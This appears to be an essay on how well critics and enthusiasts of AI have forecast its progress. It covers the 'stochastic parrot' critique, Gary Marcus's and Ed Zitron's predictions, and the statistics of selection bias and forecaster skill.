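The octopus argument doesn't allow quite the same position, because in it a lack of meaning leads to a failure that anyone could observe. The octopus can't help with the bear because it doesn't know what the words refer to. Suppose a system trained only on text did help, reliably and in new situations. Either it had learned some meaning, which would make the thesis false, or people can get such help from a system that hasn't. In that case the thesis could still be true, but it would be much less important to an employer or to anyone worried about what AI will do.

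The commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* who picked out the arithmetic claim also distinguishes a theory about who can use language from a definition. Before language models, a linguist could reasonably hold the theory that only speakers who share a social world can use language well. Fluent machines are evidence against that theory. A linguist who now says that machines can't use language *by definition* is making a different claim, even if it is worded the same way, and no machine could refute it.

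Both papers define a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. A model that also learns from captioned photographs has some evidence of what a coconut looks like, which the octopus lacked. Training that runs a model's code and rewards programs that work provides the information missing from Bender and Koller's Java example. Bender and Koller accepted that such additions might teach a system some meaning, so their argument no longer proves that Claude or ChatGPT has none.

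This doesn't mean that these systems understand everything they write. A picture can link a word to an object without showing what a speaker meant by the word. Someone who can recognise a portrait of Napoleon may still not know what a photographer wants when he says "Do a Napoleon". Training on human ratings may supply some of what is missing, but there is no agreement on how much of it would count as learning meaning.

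In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest another way to tell whether text has a communicative intent behind it: asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the text. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information about refunds that its chatbot had given a passenger. Oddly, by that test, the ruling brought the chatbot's answers closer to real communication without changing the chatbot.

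*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls this version of the critique "caged and unkillable". Engineers can't refute it, because people decide whom to hold accountable. But that makes it a claim about a machine's place in society, which implies nothing about how well the machine reasons.

### What a metaphor forbids

As a warning, "stochastic parrot" is more about people than machines. The warning would be wrong if readers trusted machine-written text only as much as it deserved. Improving the models can't prove the warning wrong, and may make excessive trust more of a problem, because people check less carefully when errors are rare.

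Bender and colleagues cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. A clumsier translation might have made readers suspicious. Salvaggio sees similar dangers in AI systems that write software, including poor code that no one is clearly responsible for.

Salvaggio also says that the 2021 definition "was not an indictment of what the system could do", and that serious criticism never depended on the systems being useless. This fits Bender's reply that the phrase was never a hypothesis. If Salvaggio and Bender are right, a language model proving a theorem doesn't hurt the forecasting record of the critics who coined the phrase, and step 2 of the argument is false of them with respect to the phrase.

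The same reply means that the phrase can't serve as a prediction, which is its most popular use. If "stochastic parrot" rules out no result, it gives no reason to expect that a model will fail at a task, that progress will stall or that jobs are safe. A person can't consistently use it as a prediction while the outcome is unknown and then call it a metaphor once the prediction fails. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the phrase's vagueness makes this easy, since critics can switch to another version of the claim when one is refuted, without acknowledging the change. The post doesn't claim that they do so deliberately, and many people who use the phrase never committed to one version.

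The 2021 paper also makes factual claims that the metaphor defence doesn't cover. One is the claim about a model of the world, and another is that models solve language tests without any understanding, "as can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data". This second claim can be tested by removing the accidental clues from the data, which should make the scores collapse, as it did for BERT. An unsolved mathematics problem is an extreme version of the same test, because it has no known answer that clues could reveal, and the best models of 2026 have passed it in several cases.

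Bender and colleagues also wrote that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". In 2021 that sounded like a narrow set of tasks. Someone who still holds this view has to include writing computer-checked proofs and working software, and the set then excludes very little desk work.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes one explicit forecast, in a footnote on speech recognition. It says that automatic captions "likely may never be" good enough to replace captions written by people, but the wording "likely may never" makes the forecast very hard to score.

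## How the critics' own predictions did

Bender and her co-authors made almost no testable forecasts, but other critics have made predictions about specific tasks and dates, and have bet money on them. One of the best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former AI entrepreneur who has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to general intelligence.

In March 2022 Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". *Deep learning* means training large networks of simple computing units on data, and all current language models depend on it. Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had reported that models improved by predictable amounts as they grew and learned from more text. Marcus objected that the researchers' measures did not capture real comprehension. He recalled in Fortune (2025) that the field was "absolutely furious" with him.

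Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall is hard to score because he gave no date or threshold. If he meant that systems built on deep learning would soon stop getting much better, he was wrong. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years.

Marcus defends a narrower reading of the essay. In early 2025 he conceded that he had not anticipated how well OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, would work. He called the essay "bang on" in most other respects, including the slowing of "pure" language models and the need to combine neural networks with software that follows explicit rules. He has a point, because companies have added a lot to text prediction, such as training by trial and error and tools that run code or check proofs. They would have had less reason to if bigger text predictors had been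 enough. But training by trial and error is itself deep learning, and anyone who planned around the essay's title would have been badly unprepared for the next four years.

### Marcus's bets

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

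- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029. Other people added to the stake, which reached $500,000 within a week, but Musk did not respond. Marcus (2022) accused him in Fortune of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three. He openly labelled this a later clarification, but it came after two years of progress and made the bet harder for an opponent to win.

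At the end of 2024 Marcus made a second bet, and this time the other side accepted. His opponent was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks and sorts them by the level of human ability they require.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
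| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; translate arbitrary proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He therefore needs at least two tasks from the bottom row. Marcus would still win if AI could do every task on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do, but none from the bottom row.

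In early 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Metaculus users also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed earlier before 2030. They thus expected him to be wrong about those earlier tasks but to win the later bet with Brundage. If Marcus does win in 2027, it will mainly show that he negotiated good terms.

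The stakes tell us more about Brundage's beliefs than about Marcus's. Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice if *he* loses. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning, p, satisfies

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p),

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus needed to think he had only a 9% chance, and he asks readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. If Marcus wins, a forecaster who was 91% sure of the opposite will get a Brier score of 0.83.

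The judges have not yet ruled on the ten tasks. In September 2026 Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That is hard to accept for one of the tasks, translating proofs into a formal language. The agreed test requires translating 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a single failure, using only results that formal libraries already contain. Two months after Marcus's count, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A model that can write such a proof can probably translate a great many published ones.

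Programming is also close. Luu says he can now spend a few minutes getting AI to build a new text-search engine with its own compiler, work that would once have cost more than $1 million. He doesn't say the code is free of bugs, though, and the result on most of the remaining tasks also depends on how many errors the judges will tolerate.

Marcus correctly rejected Musk's April 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. He offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. To win, Marcus needed to find only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not. The terms favored him, but they followed from Musk's claim, which covered every human ability.

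Marcus also makes predictions each year. Like Kurzweil, he graded himself, and he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, power use would rise, and driverless cars would stay confined to a modest number of cities. These are mostly forecasts that things would continue as they were, so a high hit rate is weak evidence of foresight. For 2026, he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", but added that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the prediction hard to disprove.

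### The Riemann hypothesis

Marcus did worst on mathematics. In September 2024, he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that the company hoped AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Claude proved the hypothesis 26 months later.

Marcus had given no date or probability, and people who knew far more mathematics were wrong too. Days before the proof, the central estimate on Metaculus was that someone would settle the question in 2035. A month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast has proved more accurate. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, and many more results followed.

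In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it would matter much outside mathematics. He argued that Claude could not have found the proof without months of guidance from Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The work also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Marcus compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion in 1997, which changed little outside chess.

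He has some standing to argue this, since he says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, agrees that checking is what matters but draws the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

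The disagreement between Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore depends on how much important work has answers that a machine can check. Much programming does, unlike contract negotiation. The chess comparison is already strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and answer questions on almost any subject.

### Zitron's predictions of collapse

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, has been far more confident than Marcus. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking it to favour right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He corrected several of ChatGPT's misreadings and discarded unfalsifiable predictions.

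Luu also discarded predictions that were almost bound to come true. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, but nearly every loss-making company has to do one or the other. OpenAI did raise the money, so a Reddit user who had marked the prediction as a failure was unfair to Zitron. Luu expects his review to contain errors. The list of predictions was also compiled by a chatbot and is not a random sample, so the review is stronger evidence about particular predictions than about Zitron's overall hit rate.

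Several of the misses were large. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025, and it grew another 30% in the first half of 2026. He thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. He also thought the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion.

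Zitron was wrong about the past as well. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. But scores on all five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rose sharply during 2025. His admirers' frequent defense that he is early rather than wrong could apply to a prediction of a market crash, but not to a claim that models had failed to improve in a year that had already ended.

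Luu points out that a person could have exactly Zitron's record and "completely reasonable reasons that just didn't pan out". Someone else could be right every time through luck. It therefore makes sense to examine arguments as well as results, but Luu thinks Zitron's arguments were also bad. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that Zitron's spreadsheet of Anthropic's revenue left out the first ten days of February and counted the first ten days of March twice.

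Zitron has said little about the predictions he got wrong. Heer (2026) notes in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* that Vanity Fair asked Zitron only one question about them, and he answered that he had learned a lot in the two years since. In the same interview he said that language models were "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without the "insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, so his figure depends on which sales he would leave out.

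Luu also finds that Zitron made fewer dated claims after writing, while standing by an earlier prediction, that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Leaving out dates makes his predictions harder to prove wrong, but it also gives readers less reason to rely on him.

### What sceptics got right

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this prediction as missed, because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and a shortage persists. The number of jobs is a better test of Hinton's advice than of his claim about performance, because hospitals could need more radiologists even if software read scans better than people. The advice was still bad, because following it would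 have made the shortage worse.

Sceptics also did well on driverless cars. Musk said in 2015 that they were two years away. Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, quotes him as saying in 2019 that he was "very confident" Tesla would have robotaxis the following year. In 2022 Marcus guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a car that could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, that year or the next, and he was right. His reason was also sound. Such systems learn from examples, and there are few examples of any particular rare event, such as a private jet parked in the car's path.

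Sam Altman predicted only that AI agents "may" start doing jobs in 2025, and that their work might noticeably affect how much companies produce. Newport found in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that agents were impressive at programming but not at other jobs. ChatGPT Agent, for example, spent 14 minutes failing to select an option from a menu on a property website. Marcus told Newport that the technology behind such agents would never deliver on the companies' promises. The failures of 2025 support Newport's conclusion about that year but are weak evidence for Marcus's prediction. One of Newport's readers had agreed with him until late 2025, when the release of an agent called OpenClaw convinced the reader that AI could soon replace some workers.

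AI's effect on the whole economy has been small so far, as most sceptics expected. Marcus cites a Bloomberg report that productivity has grown more slowly than in the dot-com years, according to the San Francisco Federal Reserve's revised estimates. But Todd and most of the LEAP panel also expected little effect by now. The small effect counts against Musk and the boldest company leaders much more than against people who forecast rapid progress on benchmarks. Step 2 of the argument is therefore true of Zitron and of some of Marcus's claims, but not of people who doubted only how quickly AI would change work.

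"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gave no dates or thresholds for its warnings, so nobody can score them properly. Its warning about misplaced trust in fluent text has held up best. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases ChatGPT had invented.

The warning about poor documentation also looks sound, because outsiders now often cannot find out how a company trained its model. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had not disclosed the model's design, training or failure rate. He said that without those details nobody could tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or useful only in mathematics.

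Costs have grown as well. Aaronson estimates that the computing for OpenAI's solution to the fluid-flow problem cost $15 million or more. That figure doesn't measure emissions or show who suffers from them, which was the paper's main concern.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was least accurate in its warning about the pursuit of benchmark scores. That pursuit produced models that can solve problems mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, whether or not the models understand anything.

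### Admitting error

Scott Aaronson was a milder sceptic. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his uncertainty about when it would arrive was "in the exponent" and it might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says that he was wrong not to take seriously the chance of a dramatic change within a decade or so.

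Aaronson partly defends his earlier view. He notes that Yudkowsky had not expected progress to come from simply making neural networks bigger, and hardly anyone else had either. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that would have let him predict it. But he changed his mind once he saw the evidence, during the pandemic, and took a job at OpenAI to work on AI safety.

His explanation of his error is useful to anyone who feels unable to predict AI. He had demanded proof from people who expected dramatic change, but not from people who expected things to stay the same. Suppose someone is unsure even of the order of magnitude, and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 1–10 years, 10–100 years, 100–1,000 years or 1,000–10,000 years. That implies a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within a century. If they carry on as though nothing will happen, they are acting on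 a much more confident forecast than the one they hold.

By September 2026 Aaronson was saying that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He criticised people who deny ever having doubted AI's latest achievement and then name a new achievement that would really impress them. In November he mocked them with the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Many readers missed the irony and scolded him for insulting the models.

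Aaronson calls changing one's mind after the event the "epistemic bare minimum". His admission doesn't improve his 2009 forecast, but it gives readers some reason to think that his current views depend on evidence and would change again if the evidence did.

Others have repeated their claims with a later date. In August 2026 Musk predicted AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which Marcus describes as the old 2025 prediction with the date moved. A new date can be an honest revision if the forecaster admits the miss and explains what changed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did this when they published their slower estimates, whereas Marcus says Musk moved his date quietly.

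Critics can also change the standard for success. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be something people can share and understand, which 17.4 million lines of code are not. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians will want to reconstruct the ideas, but he still counts the hypothesis as proved. His complaint about shifting standards applies only to people who would have accepted a computer-checked proof before AI produced one. Many mathematicians wanted proofs to provide understanding long before that.

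### Credit for being exact

Critics who never make predictions avoid the losses that Marcus risks by betting, which may seem unfair, but they also give readers no evidence of accuracy. Readers should treat such a critic's next claim much as they would treat a stranger's.

Exact forecasts are useful even when they are poor, because readers can correct for a known bias. Suppose that a critic gives ten events a 5% chance each and three of them happen. The average Brier score is

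(3 × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05²) / 10 = 0.27,

which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But a reader who notices the pattern can treat the critic's "5%" as about 30%. If three in ten similar events happen in future, the corrected forecasts will average 0.21. Ten events are too few for a precise correction, but nobody can make any correction to a critic who only hints that the technology is doomed.

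A failed prediction should count more against a forecaster who was more confident in it. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a sceptic named Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and his opponent put that chance at 4%. They agreed that one sign of a crash would be annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in 2025 or 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, more than 160 times that threshold.

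If the year ends without a crash, the likelihood ratio in the opponent's favour will be only 0.96/0.75, or about 1.3, because Remmelt said all along that he would probably lose. Remmelt deserves more credit than a critic who hinted at a crash without giving odds. Zitron does not deserve that credit, because he repeatedly dismissed as absurd events that later happened. If he had given Gemini a 0.1% chance of reaching its target, the likelihood ratio would have been 500 to 1 in favour of someone who had said 50%.

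## Picking the winners after the result is known

Step 3 of the argument is that people who expected rapid progress did better because their judgement was better. An old story about a Baltimore stockbroker shows how a perfect record can arise without any judgement. The broker writes to 1,024 strangers, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who got the correct tip, and splits them the same way. After ten weeks of this, one person has received ten correct tips in a row and may well trust him with their savings.

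The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in *Betting On Math*, found no real case of this fraud. The closest was a 2008 television show in which the magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing picks to thousands of Britons until one of them believed Brown had a foolproof system. But Ellenberg describes a legal version. Investment companies often start many funds in private, open the successful ones to the public and quietly close the rest. Once open to the public, the successful funds earn roughly the same as the median fund.

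The same selection can happen without anyone intending it. Thousands of people have published opinions about AI, and later events separate those who were right from those who were wrong, just as the broker sorted his mailing list. Gardner's *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* makes the same point about an octopus that became famous for "predicting" football results by choosing between boxes of food. The chance of calling eight coin flips correctly is 1 in 256, so when thousands of pundits make predictions, some will have perfect records by luck.

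### What a perfect record is worth

Suppose that 1,000 people answer six yes-or-no questions about AI. Twenty of them are skilled and give the right answer 90% of the time, and the other 980 guess. On average, the number with perfect records will be:

- 20 × 0.9^6 = 10.6 skilled people;
- 980 × 0.5^6 = 15.3 guessers.

The chance that someone with a perfect record is skilled is therefore 10.6/25.9, or about 41%. The record is good evidence, because the chance was only 2% before the results came in. But a journalist who interviews people with perfect records will still be talking to a guesser more often than not.

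The answer depends heavily on how common skill is. If half of the 1,000 people were skilled, someone with a perfect record would have a 97% chance of being skilled. Nobody knows what share of people who make predictions about AI are skilled.

Leaving out the misses does more damage. Imagine each person answered 12 questions, and their admirers remember only six that they got right. About 61% of guessers would get at least the six correct answers needed for such a list, and so would almost every skilled person. The likelihood ratio in favour of skill is therefore only about 1.6 for six correct answers picked from 12, compared with 34 for six out of six.

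The same reasoning applies to Matthews's evidence. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford came third and fourteenth among the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey. If the rankings were all luck, the chance that two people named in advance would both reach the top 14 is about 1 in 1,000. But Matthews named them after the results were known. If he would have been equally impressed by any two of, say, 30 well-known forecasters from their community, the chance that at least two of the 30 would reach the top 14 by luck is about 26%. He says he trusts both of them a lot in general, so he may well have picked them in advance, in which case their success is much stronger evidence.

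### When a bold success is a bad sign

A correct prediction can even be evidence of poor judgement. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study decision-making in business, argued this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. They looked at three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

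In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that the forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who foresaw a period of high inflation. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

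Fang's explanation is that people who make bold predictions tend to overestimate how likely extreme events are (The New Yorker, quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang's research on the prediction of extreme events is mentioned*). If an extreme event happens in one quarter out of 20, a cautious forecaster might give it a 5% chance every quarter and a bold one 50%. In the quarter when it happens, the bold forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 and the cautious one's is 0.90. Judging them on that quarter alone would favor the bold forecaster, even though the cautious one averages 0.05 over all 20 quarters and the bold one 0.25.

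A writer on the website Daily Speculations objected that three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, was too little, and that the measure of accuracy was unfamiliar. The first objection is reasonable, especially since the most striking figure comes from a single analyst. But the same effect appears in simulations, where data is plentiful.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know and a part that was pure chance. Chance accounted for two-thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part, and the "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5. A third forecaster did not know it and always predicted the average, zero.

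| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best at predicting the highest outcomes. Those outcomes were high mostly by chance, and only the extremist had predicted numbers that high, though without good reason.

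The result depends on chance playing a large part. If chance accounted for only a tenth of the variance, the perfect forecaster would miss the highest outcomes by about 0.3 on average, and the extremist by about 2.3. Denrell similarly contrasts stock trading, where an unskilled person can reach the top by luck, with sprinting, where an unskilled runner never wins an Olympic final. He also thinks well of Nate Silver, who predicted the winner in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election, because Silver said what many others did, but more precisely.

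AI benchmark scores have followed measurable trends, so a high forecast made a year ahead that comes true is probably more than luck. The date when AI will be able to do most jobs is much harder to predict, and someone who gets it right may resemble Sohn more than a sprinter.

If Denrell and Fang's explanation is right, an extremist should also be too high on nearly everything. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey doesn't fit that pattern, because they were too high on public concern and one programming benchmark but too low on revenue and on the tests of cybersecurity and computer use. Eric Schmidt fits it better. He was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthrough in mathematics, but he also predicted in 2025 that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists that prediction as a miss,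 though the deadline had only just passed.

### The forecasts that failed

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the most confident were leading researchers. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, includes these:

| Who | Year | What would happen | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
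| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1985 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Someone will probably have built an "ultraintelligent machine" | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | about 2010 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2001 | An AI that improves itself will reach a critical point | 2020, probably by 2010 |

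A computer did beat the world chess champion, but 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Keenable notes that Minsky disputed the magazine quotation behind his entry. Good said only that the outcome he predicted was more probable than not.

Both websites also select predictions after the result is known, but they collect failures instead of successes. A list of only misses can't show how often forecasters miss. Keenable says that its 29 entries are not a census, and that the usual mistake in the past decade was setting too short a deadline rather than wrongly predicting that AI would advance.

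The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, commissioned a broader collection of AI predictions, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that two researchers searched the online literature and found 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave dates. The dates varied widely and did not converge over time. More than a third of the dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and this was just as true of those that had already failed.

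This pattern is the stockbroker's trick spread over time. If every generation predicts human-level AI in "about 20 years" and it arrives in 2030, the people who said so in 2010 will be right. They will look wiser than those who said so in 1965 and 1985, even if they knew no more.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this mistaken finding to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error and added that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data. The study is still good evidence that people made bad predictions, but no evidence that expertise is useless.

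People who announce dates in public also tend to expect AI sooner than similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which re-examines the same collection. The collection contains only six predictions from before 1980, and those were probably too early as a group. But most computer scientists in a 1970s survey of about ten times as many people did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so the field as a whole was less wrong than its famous quotations suggest.

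Even well-qualified people with a careful plan can be badly wrong. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The organisers included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and a designer of IBM's computers. Armstrong and colleagues think the conference proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time.

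Who counts as having been right depends partly on when someone checks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he compared the field to alchemy in 1965. He correctly predicted that its optimism would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off, and that machines would struggle with the ambiguity of human language. A reader in 1985 who reasoned as Matthews does now would have trusted Dreyfus much more than Simon or Minsky. That would have worked well for the next two decades, but by 2026 it would have been a serious mistake to trust Dreyfus's view that computers could not deal with ambiguous language.

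### Is it the same group?

Step 1 depends heavily on whether Simon and Minsky belong in the same group as the people who were right. Simon and Minsky worked with programs that used hand-written rules, on computers with tiny memories, and they had no measured trend in what AI could do. Someone who extends a trend in benchmark scores shares little with them except the conclusion that progress will be fast.

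Moravec is harder to exclude because he extrapolated the growth in computing power, which is close to what many forecasters do now. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions notes that computing power did keep growing, but humanlike abilities did not arrive on his schedule. Counting his method only when it succeeds would leave another failed forecaster out of the record.

The community that Matthews trusts descends directly from the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists in the 1990s. In *A double feature on the Extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok, who read the group's archived forum, names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Minsky among its prominent members. He was surprised by how much of today's discussion of AI risk they had covered by 1996. He also reviewed seven Extropians' predictions from 1995 of when several technologies would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and machines that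 eat asteroids and reproduce. Matthews cites the review for an example of such speculation "going badly wrong".

Matthews mentions Yudkowsky's failed forecast of 2001 in passing, but it belongs in the record. Yudkowsky made it himself, so it counts however the group is defined. It also came with the early concern about AI for which Aaronson and others now give him credit. When the failures are included, people in this tradition have a good record of predicting that AI would eventually matter enormously, but a poor record of predicting when. The failures therefore count most against their dates for future events, and much less against their judgement that AI deserved attention.

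### Many forecasts, one bet

A long list of correct predictions can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In the example of the 1,000 forecasters, the six questions were independent. Suppose instead that all six depend on whether AI progress turns out faster than people expect. Each guesser now makes one choice, "fast" or "slow", and half of them, 490 people, get a perfect record. So do 18 of the skilled people, who judge that one fact correctly 90% of the time. The chance that a perfect record indicates skill falls from 41% to 18/508, or 3.5%.

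Real questions lie somewhere between these extremes. A standard formula says that n questions with an average correlation of r between them are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the result is just under 2. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 8. Someone who publishes 40 correct forecasts of benchmark scores may thus have passed only a few separate tests.

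The same formula applies to people as well as questions. Members of one community read the same essays and discuss the same charts, so twenty of them who expected fast progress may have been repeating one shared judgement. Naming Cotra, Wildeford and Aschenbrenner adds less evidence than naming three people who had reached the same view separately.

In both the Metaculus prize tournament and the AI Digest survey, however, forecasters were too low on some measures and too high on others, so someone who answered "more than people think" to every question would have done badly on some of them. A forecaster who correctly predicts which measures will move quickly and which won't has shown more than a general belief in fast progress.

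The correlation also makes sceptics' errors less damning. A sceptic who assumes that language models will stop improving can make dozens of failed predictions from that one mistake. Those failures should reduce the sceptic's confidence in the assumption, but counting each one as separate evidence of bad judgement would exaggerate the case against them.

### Predicting a result and explaining it afterwards

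In a related debate, philosophers of science distinguish between facts that a theory *predicts*, which nobody used in building it, and facts that it *accommodates*, which someone designed it to fit. Most people feel that a successful prediction is better evidence for the theory, but the reason is not obvious, since the theory and the fact are the same in both cases.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), base their answer on *overfitting*, which means fitting a theory to accidents in the data as well as to the underlying pattern. Suppose an AI system scores 10%, 20%, 25%, 45% and 50% on a test in five successive years. A straight line misses some of these scores by up to five points and predicts about 62% for the sixth year. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it then predicts −40% for the sixth year,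 which is impossible.

Someone who has already seen the data may have chosen the flexible curve, and its perfect fit would not reveal the overfitting. A successful prediction is evidence that the theorist avoided this by balancing simplicity against fit. On this account, fitting a theory to known facts (accommodation) is fine as long as the method guards against overfitting, as a straight line does here. Other philosophers, such as Dellsén (2025) in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, go further and argue that accommodation has a benefit of its own.

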